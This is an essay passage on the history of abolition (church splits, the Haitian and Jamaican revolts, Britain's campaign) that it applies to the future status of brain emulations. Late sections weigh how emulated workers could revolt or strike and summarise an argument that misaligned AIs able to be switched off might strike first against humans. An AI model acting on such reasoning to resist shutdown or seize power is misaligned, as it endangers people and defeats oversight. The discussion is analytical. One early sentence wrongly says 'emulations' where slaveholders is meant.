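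Where people lived had a good deal to do with which reading of scripture they preferred. In 1844 the national conference of the Methodist Episcopal Church asked James Andrew, a bishop from Georgia who had acquired slaves through inheritance and marriage, to stop acting as bishop for as long as he owned them. Southern Methodists formed their own church the next year. Baptists split over whether slaveholders could be missionaries. When Alabama Baptists asked, the national mission board said it would not appoint one, and in May 1845 southerners founded the Southern Baptist Convention in Augusta, Georgia. In both denominations, the northern and southern churches had the same scriptures and almost the same theology.

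The splits also show a limit of church discipline. In Pennsylvania the few Quakers who refused to give up their slaves had to leave a community that their neighbours still belonged to. By 1844 southern Methodists and Baptists were numerous enough to leave together, and a slaveholder could then belong to a respectable church that did not require him to free his slaves. Owners of emulations could also escape church discipline by founding a denomination, if they were rich enough, or by no longer going to church.

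### One mould and an immortal soul

Religious abolitionists assumed that a slave was a human being with the same ancestry and the same kind of soul as the master. Edmundson asked, "Did not God make us all of one mould?" and then whether Christ had shed his blood for everyone. The Golden Rule needs some such premise to rule out slavery, because nobody thinks it forbids owning objects such as ploughs.

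Stringfellow accepted the premise, and even argued that slavery was good for Africans because it brought them within reach of the gospel. Believing that slaves had souls therefore did not by itself free anyone, but it did give some churches a reason to quarrel with slaveholders. Planters often kept preachers away from their slaves because they feared what people might conclude from hearing that Christ died for all. Brown explains that this frustrated evangelical missionaries and pushed some of them towards opposing slavery itself. Their successors later made up part of Britain's mass campaign. If Christians thought that emulations had no souls, they would not send missionaries to them, and this conflict with owners would not arise.

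It is hard to say whether an emulation would meet the premise. It would have no parents and no body descended from Adam, but its mind would come from somebody who had both. Catholics hold that God creates each soul directly, so scanning a brain could not copy a soul, though God might give the emulation a new one. When an embryo splits into identical twins, Catholics accept that the twins are two people with two souls, although one began as part of the other. A believer could likewise accept that an emulation and its original each have a soul, but would then have to accept the same of a million copies made in an afternoon. A believer who found that absurd might conclude that none of the copies had a soul.

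The original's death makes the question harder, because most Christians would say that a dead person's soul has gone to God. If so, a program that had that person's memories and asked for a priest would be either a new person or not a person at all.

### What religious bodies have said so far

No major religious body appears to have ruled on whether an emulation would be a person. Their statements about AI mostly concern how people should use it, though a few also say what a machine cannot be.

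The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is the most detailed of these. It holds that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, because intelligence belongs to a whole person in whom body and soul form a single nature. It adds that human intelligence develops through bodily life, with its feelings and relationships, while AI learns from data. This second argument is weaker against an emulation than against a chatbot, since an emulation would remember its original's childhood as its own. The argument about body and soul would still apply in full, and a Catholic owner could cite it.

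Later Catholic teaching has been wary of the whole project. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) criticizes posthumanism and transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. According to Mares (2026), it warns that people who trust machines completely may replace the living God with a "virtual God." In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued his first encyclical, or formal letter of teaching, *Magnifica Humanitas*. In a speech at its launch, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) listed machine consciousness among the goals that people wrongly expect to save them.

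Black Catholic Messenger reports that in the encyclical Leo XIV also describes the Vatican's full condemnation of slavery as belated. It came only in 1888, when Leo XIII wrote to the bishops of Brazil eight days before Brazil abolished slavery. Rowlands told the National Catholic Reporter that Leo XIV does not want a later pope to have to apologise for failing to recognise new forms of slavery. She was talking about human beings, and Catholics could extend the warning to emulations only if they first accepted emulations as persons. The history is still discouraging, because the Church had always believed that enslaved Africans had souls and yet did not fully condemn slavery until 1888.

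The plainest Protestant statement comes from the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, a body that slaveholders' allies founded in 1845 and that apologised in 1995 for having defended slavery. The 2019 statement of principles on AI denies that people should assign any technology human identity, worth, dignity or moral agency. Anyone who classed an emulation as technology could apply this denial word for word, though the signatories were not writing about copied brains.

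In 2024, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the largest Mormon church, published principles for its own use of AI, which do not address the status of machines. The church's scripture describes spirit as a refined kind of matter, and the unofficial Mormon Transhumanist Association has argued for years that the faith is compatible with such technologies. But the church also teaches that each person's spirit existed before birth, and it has not explained where a copy's spirit would come from.

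Jewish law has an older precedent in the golem, an artificial man brought to life by mystical means. In the early eighteenth century Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi decided that a golem could not count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. In a story in the Talmud, a rabbi destroys such a creature when it fails to answer him, and Ashkenazi reasoned that this was not murder because the creature had not formed inside a human womb. An emulation would answer, but it would still fail Ashkenazi's test because it had not formed in a womb. Muslims who hold that God breathes the spirit into a child before birth might reach a similar conclusion, though no leading Islamic authority seems to have considered emulations. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Vatican-backed Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2023, and Buddhist leaders joined in 2024, but it concerns matters such as transparency and accountability.

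Evidence about ordinary believers is scarce. The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found in 2018 that people who cared more about purity were more likely to condemn uploading a mind, while people who knew more science fiction were more likely to approve. That is some reason to expect resistance among religious people. But people can disapprove of the procedure without denying rights to whoever comes out of it, just as a Catholic can condemn in vitro fertilisation and still regard the child as a full human being.

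The Dalai Lama has come closest to discussing a copied mind. In conversations with scientists in 1987, he said he could not rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer, if the machine became able to support one, and joked that a computer scientist might be reborn that way. His opinion does not bind other Buddhists. Still, Buddhists are taught not to harm any being that can suffer, whether or not it has a permanent soul, so an emulation's supporters would not have to show that it has one. But this teaching did not stop Buddhist monasteries in Burma and Sri Lanka from owning slaves for centuries, though slaves could certainly suffer.

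## The revolt in Saint-Domingue

The Quakers around Philadelphia gave up their slaves slowly and mostly by choice, but in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, the slaves forced an end to slavery. They revolted in August 1791, won emancipation from French officials two years later, and then defeated an army that Napoleon sent to take back control. No other slave revolt has ended slavery throughout a country.

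The John Carter Brown Library's *The Other Revolution* puts the colony's population in 1789 at about 30,000 white people, a similar number of free people of colour, and between 465,000 and 500,000 slaves. Slaves made up nearly nine-tenths of the population, compared with at most 57 percent in South Carolina. Many of the free people of colour were the children of white planters. As a group, they owned about a third of the slaves, according to Popkin's *The Haitian Revolution (1791-1804)* (2014), and they supplied most of the militia that kept the slaves under control.

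French ministers worried about a revolt long before it began. A royal order of 1784 forbade plantation managers to mutilate slaves or give them more than 50 lashes, but the colony's high courts refused to apply it until the government had weakened it.

### From the rising to emancipation

The French Revolution of 1789 turned the colony's free people against each other. White colonists split into "patriots", who supported the revolution, and "royalists", who did not, and each side accused the other of arming slaves. Free people of colour wanted the same rights as whites. One of them, Vincent Ogé, led a small armed rising, and the colonial authorities executed him on the wheel in February 1791. EHNE, a French online encyclopedia of European history, attributes the rapid spread of the slave revolt mainly to these divisions. The revolt's leaders were mostly coachmen, foremen and craftsmen, who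 worked close enough to white people to know about the quarrels.

The leaders met on a plantation on 14 August and the revolt broke out eight days later. By the planters' account, it destroyed more than 200 sugar plantations in the northern province. The leaders did not at first ask for an end to slavery. Jean-François Papillon, a coachman who had become a fugitive, offered to persuade his followers to go back to work. In return he wanted an amnesty, freedom for 50 leaders and 400 officers, and an end to whipping and solitary confinement. Later the rebels also asked for three free days a week. The whites refused any concessions, although Papillon's terms would have freed only about one slave in a thousand.

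The colonists preferred to win over individual allies with rewards. They freed a slave driver named Jean and ordered a silver medal for him because he had helped catch a rebel leader. In April 1792 the legislature in Paris gave free people of colour full political rights, partly to get their help against the slaves.

By the end of 1792 the revolt was close to failing. French troops had recovered most of the colony, and many rebels had retreated to the Spanish side of the island. Then France went to war with Spain and Britain. The king of Spain began paying the rebels, and a British force prepared to invade from Jamaica. Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, the commissioners sent from France to restore order, had arrived with only 6,000 soldiers, and many whites refused to obey the commissioners. In June 1793 a white faction tried to seize the main city, Cap Français. The commissioners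 promised freedom to any rebel slaves who fought for the French Republic, and with the rebels' help they won the battle, though the city burned down.

On 29 August Sonthonax freed every slave in the north, and by October he and Polverel had extended emancipation to the whole colony. The decree, as translated in Macmillan's *Liberty for All?*, opens with the French declaration that men are born free and equal in rights. Sonthonax was a committed revolutionary and may well have meant it. But when he later had to defend himself in Paris, he argued that freeing the slaves had given the Republic 200,000 new soldiers in a single day.

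The National Convention, the legislature in Paris, had the formal power to end slavery. It heard the news months later and at first distrusted it. On 4 February 1794 three delegates from the colony, one black, one white and one of mixed descent, explained what had happened, and the deputies voted at once to abolish slavery in all French colonies. The *Decree of the National Convention of 4 February 1794*, as reproduced by Liberty, Equality, Fraternity, also made every man living in the colonies a French citizen, whatever his colour. The decree had little effect where France had no army of former slaves. Planters on Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, refused to apply it.

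In Saint-Domingue, the decree helped win over Toussaint Louverture, a former slave and the most capable rebel commander, who had been fighting for Spain. He changed sides in May 1794, and by 1801 he governed the whole island. He kept slavery illegal but made most former slaves continue working on the plantations for pay.

### Napoleon's attempt to restore slavery

Napoleon took power in 1799 but could not send an army past the British navy until France and Britain made peace in late 1801. He then sent about 40,000 soldiers and sailors to Saint-Domingue under his brother-in-law, General Leclerc. BnF's *The 1802 Expedition to Saint-Domingue (Haiti) and the Louisiana Purchase* describes how Louverture's army burned the ports and fought on from the interior, but had to accept a ceasefire in April 1802. Leclerc deported Louverture to France, where he died in prison.

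In May, Napoleon's government passed a law that kept slavery in the colonies Britain was handing back. The law, reproduced in The Napoleon Series' *Law for Re-establishing Slavery in the French Colonies* (2000), does not mention Saint-Domingue, but its final article let the government make any rules it liked for the colonies for ten years, regardless of earlier laws. Leclerc never officially restored slavery in Saint-Domingue because he needed the black soldiers who had joined him at the ceasefire. But the soldiers could see slavery returning in Guadeloupe, another French island, and by the autumn most of them had gone over to the rebels.

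Yellow fever was meanwhile destroying Leclerc's army. Most residents were immune, probably because they had caught a mild form of the disease in childhood or soon after they arrived. In peacetime, newcomers came a few at a time, and the French garrison lost only about 6 percent of its men a year. A wartime expedition crowded thousands of men with no immunity into the ports at once. Britain occupied parts of the colony from 1793 to 1798, and *Yellow Fever in the 1790s* (Geggus 1979) calculates that about 12,700 of the 20,200 British soldiers sent there died, some 95 percent of them from disease. Leclerc's expedition lost almost 25,000 of 35,000 men in nine months, though more of them died in battle than in the British force.

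Leclerc drowned thousands of prisoners and planned to kill every black adult in the colony, but he died of yellow fever in November 1802. His successor continued the killing. When war with Britain resumed in May 1803, the British navy blockaded the ports while Jean-Jacques Dessalines, a former slave who had been Louverture's second-in-command, besieged them by land. The French surrendered Cap Français in November, and on 1 January 1804 Dessalines declared the independence of Haiti. He then ordered the massacre of most of the remaining white colonists, fearing that they would encourage another invasion.

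France did not recognise the new country until 1825, when it sent warships and demanded 150 million gold francs. Many have long called the payment a ransom, according to UN News' *How Haiti paid for its freedom* (2025). Officially the money compensated planters for lost property, including the people they had owned, but the United Nations says the sum far exceeded their losses. On the agreement's 200th anniversary, President Macron called it an injustice and announced a joint commission of historians, but he did not directly address Haiti's demand for reparations (Nouvian and Corbet, *France says it was unjust to Haiti*, 2025). The commission had published no report by February 2026, according to Odigène's *Tension and Uncertainty Mark the Work of the CNHRR and Franco-Haitian Commission* (2026).

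### Why the revolt in Jamaica failed

The rebels in Saint-Domingue outnumbered their masters and had mountains and a friendly border nearby. Yellow fever, wars between empires and hatred among the masters also helped them. A later revolt in Jamaica gives some idea of which of these advantages mattered most.

On 25 December 1831, up to 60,000 of Jamaica's 300,000 slaves joined a revolt led by Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon who had planned a peaceful general strike. As in Saint-Domingue, slaves heavily outnumbered free people, and the island had mountains and yellow fever. But Britain was at peace, no foreign power was supplying the rebels, and free people were not fighting each other. The revolt lasted 11 days. Fourteen people died on the colony's side and at least 307 on the rebels'.

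Two islands are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that the other advantages counted for little without war and divisions among the masters. Even yellow fever did most of its damage because rival empires kept shipping in fresh soldiers. The garrison in Jamaica had lost less than 4 percent of its men a year in 1790 and 1791.

In August 1833, less than 20 months after the Jamaican rising ended, Parliament passed a law to free the slaves in most British colonies. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that by then Britain could only choose between emancipation from above and emancipation from below. Members of Parliament knew what had happened in Saint-Domingue, and another revolt might last longer than the 11 days of the Jamaican one. The colonists also blamed white missionaries for the rising and took revenge on them, which hurt the colonists' cause because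 the missionaries had many supporters in British churches.

There are good reasons to give the Jamaican rising less credit. Slaves had revolted in Barbados in 1816 and in Demerara, on the South American coast, in 1823, and Parliament had not freed anybody. By 1833 electoral reform had roughly halved the pro-slavery bloc in the House of Commons. The rebels in Jamaica had also been following the campaign in London, so the campaign helped to cause the rising as well as being helped by it. And after Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia, four months before Jamaica's, a legislature full of slaveholders made the slave laws harsher.

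The rising probably affected when Britain freed its slaves more than whether it did. It made slavery look more expensive and more brutal to a government that had to pay for the troops and was already under pressure to end it. Virginia's lawmakers faced the same kind of threat, but they owned slaves themselves and lived among them.

### Baker's model and the case of farmed animals

Mauricio Baker's *What Helped the Voiceless?* (2020) compares the abolition of slavery in many countries with the extension of the vote to poorer people. In Baker's model, one group decides whether to give another lasting legal protection or political representation, based mostly on what it expects to gain or lose. Exclusion tends to last where exploitation is profitable, where the deciding group would lose a lot by including the other, and where war or racism encourages contempt for the excluded group. The excluded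 group does better if it can resist, if somebody powerful wants it as an ally, if other countries apply pressure, or if people sympathise with it.

Baker concludes that the influence of excluded groups did much more than benevolence to cause these changes. In Haiti and the American South, slavery ended only after force had removed the governments that profited from it. In New England, where slavery was less profitable, it ended early. Baker also suggests that sympathy often grew after a group had gained its rights, because people got used to the new rules and the businesses that depended on the old rules had disappeared. If so, people who expect moral progress to free the next group are partly mistaking a result of freedom for its cause.

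Baker is not a historian and warns readers to treat the conclusions with caution. The model also came from the cases it explains, so its fit with them is unsurprising. The Quakers fit it only in part. Freeing people cost them little, which is one of Baker's conditions, but the people they freed had not forced them to do it. A group with no leverage at all is a better test of the model.

Farmed animals cannot organise a strike, enlist in an army or complain to a court, and no foreign power wants them as allies. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and the number is growing. Lack of sympathy does not fully explain this. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, 11 years before it passed the law that freed its slaves, and William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary fight against the slave trade, helped found the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty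 to Animals in 1824. Some governments now ban the worst cages for hens, but farmers still own the hens and decide when to kill them.

This is roughly what Baker would expect, but the case has an obvious weakness, since most people think a pig matters much less than a human being and might go on eating pigs even if pigs could riot. Children are a useful comparison because adults regard them as human, yet they have hardly more leverage than animals. Baker finds that laws against cruelty to children came very quickly once organisations began to ask for them, and attributes this to their low cost. That example leaves out child labour. Where children's work was profitable, reform took much longer, and British textile mills could still employ eight-year-olds in the early 1870s.

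If people came to regard emulations as persons, emulations might be in a similar position to the children in the mills, who had plenty of sympathy but whose work a large industry needed. Emulations might have less protection than hens if people regarded them as software, because nobody would think they could be treated cruelly.

### What leverage emulations would have

Emulations could easily outnumber their owners by more than the slaves of Saint-Domingue outnumbered theirs. The planters, however, also knew dangerously little about the people they had bought. Many of the rebels were Africans captured in war who knew how to use firearms and cavalry, which, EHNE notes, their buyers did not suspect. An emulation's owner would know the original's life story and how earlier copies had behaved. But an owner who staffed a workforce with copies of one mind would take a risk that no planter took,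 because a grievance serious enough to make one copy rebel might make them all rebel.

Speed would give emulations more time to think. To emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, the eight days between the planning meeting and the revolt of 1791 would feel like about 22 years. A group of them could spend a working lifetime discussing its situation before the owner's next monthly meeting. But a nervous owner could slow them down, or pause them for a week that they would not experience. The owner could also employ other emulations, running just as fast, to watch them.

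Backups would make the biggest difference to a revolt by emulated workers. Louverture's soldiers could resist Leclerc partly because they had ten years of fighting experience, which he could not erase. His plan to kill all the black adults in the colony would also have destroyed the workforce that made the colony valuable. An owner of emulations could delete a rebellious workforce and start an earlier version of it the same day.

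Emulations would also have no obvious substitute for the mountains or yellow fever. The planters did not control the mountains, which helped the rebels, but every emulation would depend on a computer that somebody controls. Yellow fever killed invading soldiers wherever they camped, without the rebels having to do anything.

A government at war with an owner's country might still offer freedom to the emulations there, as Spain and France did to the rebels and other governments did in later wars. But copying would give it less reason to make this offer. When a slave crossed into Spanish territory, the planter lost a worker and Spain gained a soldier. A rival that obtained an emulation's file could put its own copies to work without bargaining with the emulation, and the owner would keep the original workforce.

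Owners could also divide the emulations. Free people of colour in Saint-Domingue had good reason to side with the whites after receiving political rights in 1792, and free emulations with savings might have similar reason to side with owners against a revolt by enslaved ones. The owners might also unite more easily than the 30,000 whites in Saint-Domingue, who never did. If ownership of emulations were as concentrated as ownership of AI computing power is now, the main owners would be few enough to meet in one room.

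Even a successful revolt would leave emulations dependent on other people. Haiti defeated the French army, but two decades later, with French warships off its coast, it still had to pay France for recognition. Emulations that took control of their computers would need electricity, repairs and new chips, and whoever supplied these could set a price.

Emulated workers' best leverage would probably be their work. If banks and power stations relied on emulations, a refusal to work could do serious damage before anyone had restored replacements from backups, and the replacements would lack whatever the strikers had learned since the last backup. This might be enough to win better conditions from an owner who needed the work done quickly, but it is much less leverage than the rebels in Saint-Domingue had with an army, mountains and the support of the king of Spain.

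### Rights as a way to avoid a fight

People might also grant rights because they fear a conflict, even one they would expect to win. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, make this argument for advanced AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider AIs that have goals humans don't share and could do serious harm. If humans can switch off such an AI whenever they like, the AI has a reason to attack first. Humans can foresee this, so they have a reason to attack even sooner.

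Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, and a war in which both attack is worth 1 to each. A surprise attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. If the other side stays peaceful, attacking gives 4 instead of 3. If the other side attacks, fighting back gives 1 instead of 0. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

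Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI that can sell its work and keep the money would lose that income in a war, and the humans who buy from it would lose its services. If trade adds 2 to the value of peace for both sides, peace is worth 5 and a surprise attack is still worth only 4. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to keep the peace because it would give the two sides no reason to keep dealing with each other.

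Trade would not guarantee peace. With these numbers, a side that expects an attack should still attack, because it gets 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so peace requires each side to trust the other. In Saint-Domingue, the planters rejected Papillon's offer in 1791, though it would have required them to give up little, and they eventually lost everything. France freed all the slaves in 1794, and they fought for France against Britain and Spain. But war broke out again in 1802, when the former slaves came to believe that France would take their freedom back. Granting rights may only postpone the fight if a later government can cancel them.

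The main objection to the proposal is that the rights would also make AIs more powerful. An AI with property could buy computers, hire people and lobby governments, and humans would pay for much of it. Trade also protects humans only as long as they have something to sell that AIs could not take more easily by force. A defender of the proposal can reply with comparative advantage, the principle that even somebody who is better at every job gains by leaving some of the work to others. But this does not guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on, and AIs might have other uses for the land and energy that keep people alive.

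For emulations, the argument may fail for the opposite reason, that they would be too weak. Salib and Goldstein assume an AI that could do serious damage. An owner who can safely pause or delete an emulation has nothing to fear from it, and gains nothing by paying it to stay peaceful. Low wages would weaken the argument further, because a free emulation that barely covers its running costs has little except its life to lose by fighting. Emulations in that position would need free people to campaign for them, as many people in Britain did for slaves they had never met.

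## Britain's campaign against the slave trade and slavery

For half a century, people in Britain petitioned Parliament on behalf of slaves thousands of miles away. Parliament had the power to decide, but no slave could vote for it, and neither could most of the petitioners. Even after the reform of 1832, only about one man in seven had the vote. Historians still argue about whether Parliament gave way because slavery was wrong or because Britain no longer needed it.

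### From the committee of 1787 to the Act of 1807

Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783 without success. Four years later twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to campaign against it. They targeted the trade rather than slavery itself because they expected slavery to decline steadily once planters could no longer buy new captives. They also publicized facts about the trade that people already partly knew. Their best-known print was a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into the hold.

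Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), count 102 petitions against the slave trade in 1788 and 519 in 1791–92. The later petitions had about 390,000 signatures, equivalent to nearly a fifth of all adult men. More people signed them than had voted for the Parliament that received them. The House of Commons passed a bill against the trade in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved it.

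War with revolutionary France then held up the campaign for more than a decade. Few abolitionists were republicans, but republicans supported abolition, and conservatives feared that any reform might lead to revolution. Napoleon helped the abolitionists when he restored slavery in 1802, because British politicians could then present abolition as proof that they were better than the French. In 1806 a new coalition government banned the supply of slaves to colonies captured from France, arguing that Britain would probably have to return those colonies. Opponents accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of using the national interest as a cover for abolition. Grenville answered that if the ban did amount to abolition, he would be glad of it. In February 1807 Parliament voted to ban the whole slave trade.

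### Emancipation and the navy

Slavery did not decline as the committee had hoped, and planters treated their slaves no better. In 1823 abolitionists began to campaign for emancipation, and by 1831 their national society had 1,300 local branches. In May 1833 they sent Parliament over 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, about twice the number of voters in the country. That summer Parliament passed the emancipation act, which paid the owners £20 million and required the slaves to serve several years of "apprenticeship". Another round of petitions ended the apprenticeship in 1838.

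The Royal Navy also tried to stop other countries' slave trade. It could not lawfully search a foreign ship in peacetime without a treaty, so slave traders sailed under the flags of countries that had not agreed to searches. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises a study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that over 14 percent of the fleet was on anti-slavery patrol at the peak, around 1850. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But traders shipped more than 2 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, so the navy rescued fewer than one in ten.

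Gwee and Tan conclude that the patrols had a modest effect and that the trade collapsed only when Brazil, its biggest market, outlawed it in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80 percent of the trade, because they count British pressure on Brazil. In the summer of 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Cuba, the last large market, banned slave imports in 1867.

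Many admirals disliked the patrols and wanted the ships elsewhere. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, records that Parliament defeated a motion to end them in 1850. Gwee and Tan studied members' votes on the patrols and found that ideology best explained support for them.

### Whether slavery was already in decline

In *Capitalism and Slavery*, Eric Williams, who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that Britain gave up slavery when it no longer served British economic interests. He rejected the Victorian historians' view of the campaign as a triumph of virtue. By his account, profits from the slave trade had helped to pay for Britain's first factories, but manufacturers later had less need of the sugar islands. Planters relied on laws that kept foreign sugar out of Britain, and manufacturers came to see these laws as an obstacle to their own exports.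 Competition from rival growers was also making British sugar less profitable.

The historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had acted against its own economic interest. The figures are evidence against a decline before Britain banned the trade in 1807. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in the competing slave economies more than tripled.

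Most historians now side with Drescher. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, says that research in the 1970s disproved Williams's claim about falling profits, but that his claim about free-trade ideas lasted longer. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, defend another part of Williams's argument. They point out that sugar could remain very profitable and still shrink as a share of a fast-growing economy. Planters as rich as ever would then have had fewer allies, because more of Britain's other rich people made their money from something else.

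Unlike the owners Domar described, who lose nothing by freeing a slave, British planters therefore had a great deal to lose, and they fought abolition to the end.

### What it cost, and who was willing to pay

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain 1.78 percent of national income a year for sixty years, from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income, yearly average |
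|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Payment to slaveholders | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Patrols, courts and diplomacy | 0.05 |

These items add up to 1.95, not 1.78. The difference is exactly the 0.17 for exports to West Africa, perhaps because the first item already includes goods sold there. The government spent money only on the patrols and the payment to slaveholders, which total 0.14. Most of the rest is trade that Britain would otherwise have done, which nobody can measure precisely. Even so, the cost was very large for a moral cause. Rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of their income in aid without commercial strings between 1975 and 1996, and Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.81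 percent.

Kaufmann and Pape put the British dead at about 5,000, including soldiers in West African garrisons and members of inland expeditions. A History Reclaimed webinar gives more than 2,000 casualties for the naval campaign. According to both, disease killed most of them.

Some supporters of abolition were willing to lose money by it. In 1789, for example, 769 Sheffield cutlers told Parliament that they expected to lose sales to Africa but wanted the slave trade abolished anyway. Kaufmann and Pape do not think concern for strangers explains this willingness. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons already considered slavery wrong but had done nothing about it.

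The people who did act were mostly Dissenters, Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England. They had to pay tithes to that church and marry in its chapels, and the law kept them out of universities and many public offices. Colonial planters persecuted Dissenting missionaries, and the Church of England owned two plantations in Barbados. Many Dissenters came to see the planters, the bishops and the aristocracy as parts of one corrupt system. They also believed that God punished whole nations, so they saw fighting slavery as part of saving England. Some took the loss of the American colonies as a warning.

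Dissenters were still a small minority, and only about thirty members of the Commons, nicknamed the "Saints", were firmly committed to abolition. Politicians usually build a majority by logrolling, in which each side votes for the other's favourite bill. The Saints had little to trade, because they disagreed with each other about most other issues and would not compromise on slavery. Party leaders helped them anyway, because abolition was popular, made an aristocratic Parliament look responsive, and mostly hurt people overseas. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll." After 1832 Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters, more than the usual gap between the two main parties, so neither party could safely ignore them.

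The public would pay only so much. Britain taxed foreign sugar heavily, which kept slave-grown sugar out but cost consumers over £5 million a year. In 1841 a government fell after proposing to cut the tax. But in 1846, after a popular campaign for free trade, Parliament began to tax all sugar equally. Sales of slave-grown sugar boomed, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa had climbed to more than 78,000 people a year.

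Kaufmann and Pape drew their theory from this one case, so the case cannot confirm it. They also contrast domestic reform with concern for strangers too sharply. Dissenters feared God's anger over slavery, and so included it in their campaign to clean up England, only because they already believed that Africans were people whom God cared about.

### Petitions, factories and votes

Figueroa and Fouka ask why the campaign grew when it did. In their model, a group joins a campaign against slavery if

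*v* ≥ *y* + *c*/*p*,

where *v* is how strongly the group's values favour abolition, *y* the income it gets from slavery, *c* the cost of campaigning and *p* how much its support would raise the chance of success. Powerful groups have a larger *p*, and *c* falls as more people join. Quakers had such strong values that they moved first. Factory owners had liberal values and little income from slavery, and as industry grew they became rich enough to make a difference. Their support then made it easier for shopkeepers and craftsmen to join.

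To test this, Figueroa and Fouka assigned 12,124 petitions against the slave trade or slavery, sent between 1788 and 1833, to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. Because there are no yearly figures for industry in each parish, they estimated its growth from the coal under the parish or the water mills there in the fifteenth century, combined with the national growth of coal use or industry. Petitions rose about 19 percent more in parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and about 21 percent more in parishes with the most mills than in those with none. The industrialising parishes also sent more petitions for parliamentary reform and Catholic rights, but not more in defence of slavery.

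Figueroa and Fouka also looked at individual signers, because parish data can't show who signed a petition. Fire destroyed most of Parliament's old petitions in 1834, but one that Manchester sent to the Lords in 1806 survives, with 2,348 signatures. Family historians had used trade directories to find the occupations of 281 signers. Manufacturers were the largest group, with 43, and tended to sign early. There were 42 textile workers, although Manchester had far more workers than factory owners. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because seven-eighths of the signers have no known occupation, and trade directories were more likely to list factory owners than weavers.

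The votes of 1833 are stronger evidence. Members of Parliament with industrial interests were 36 percentage points more likely than other members to vote at least once with the anti-slavery side, for example to pay slaveholders less. The gap was still 27 points after Figueroa and Fouka allowed for each member's party, religion, education and constituency. Slave owners were 21 points less likely to vote that way.

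Only one of the 25 industrialists in Parliament had any link to a slave plantation, so it is hard to tell whether they voted their conscience or had nothing to lose. Figueroa and Fouka compared the other groups. About 30 percent of merchants had ties to slavery, but only about 7 percent of members with noble titles did. If money alone decided votes, merchants should have resisted abolition more than nobles. Instead, merchants were roughly neutral and nobles leaned against it, though the estimate for nobles just misses statistical significance.

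Figueroa and Fouka then measured values from about 7,800 speeches. They counted words about harm and fairness, which they call universalist, and subtracted words about loyalty and authority. Industrialists scored higher than other members even when they were not debating slavery, and nobles scored lower. Slave owners talked much like other members, which suggests that people do not simply adopt the values that suit their income. Views on free trade did not predict votes on slavery, which counts against the part of Williams's argument that had survived Drescher's criticism.

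The evidence about economic interest is stronger than the evidence about values. Figueroa and Fouka's data included only 25 industrialists, and when they compared members of Parliament speaking in the same debate, the difference in moral language halved and was no longer statistically significant. They also cannot explain why factory owners would have been more universalist. The Quakers remain the better example of people whose values cost them money.

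### Why people who disliked slavery did nothing

The historian Christopher Brown has spent much of his career studying the gap between disapproving of something and acting against it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes walking past homeless people on his way to work in New York, thinking that somebody should help, and then remembering that he is late. Eighteenth-century readers reacted similarly to accounts of the slave trade. They were horrified, but they thought of slavery as the way the world worked and found it hard to see what one person could do.

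According to Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the American Revolution made slavery useful in an argument. British writers mocked colonists who demanded liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists answered that British merchants had shipped the slaves to them. Neither side meant to free anybody, but both treated slavery as something people could be blamed for. That made opposing slavery a way to look good, and the British wanted to feel virtuous after losing the war.

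People then used the cause for different purposes. Evangelicals hoped to make piety fashionable, and Clarkson, who was in his twenties, wanted to make a name for himself. Brown does not think this made them insincere. In his view, nearly everyone who acts on a moral belief also has other reasons, and a movement grows when it serves many people's purposes. He adds that the abolitionists hardly ever asked slaves what they wanted.

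Brown's account fits well with Kaufmann and Pape's, since both explain a moral campaign by how it benefited the campaigners. It also helps address a difficulty in Figueroa and Fouka's model, which treats values as fixed. Many Britons held much the same view of slavery in 1760 as in 1790, but in 1760 nobody had given them an occasion to act on it.

### Whether abolition could have failed

The philosopher William MacAskill uses Brown's research in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was not inevitable. MacAskill thinks that values were unusually open to change in the late eighteenth century, and that the choices of activists, politicians and rebellious slaves determined how they changed. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown puts more emphasis on how unusual the circumstances were than MacAskill, who stresses what individuals did with them.

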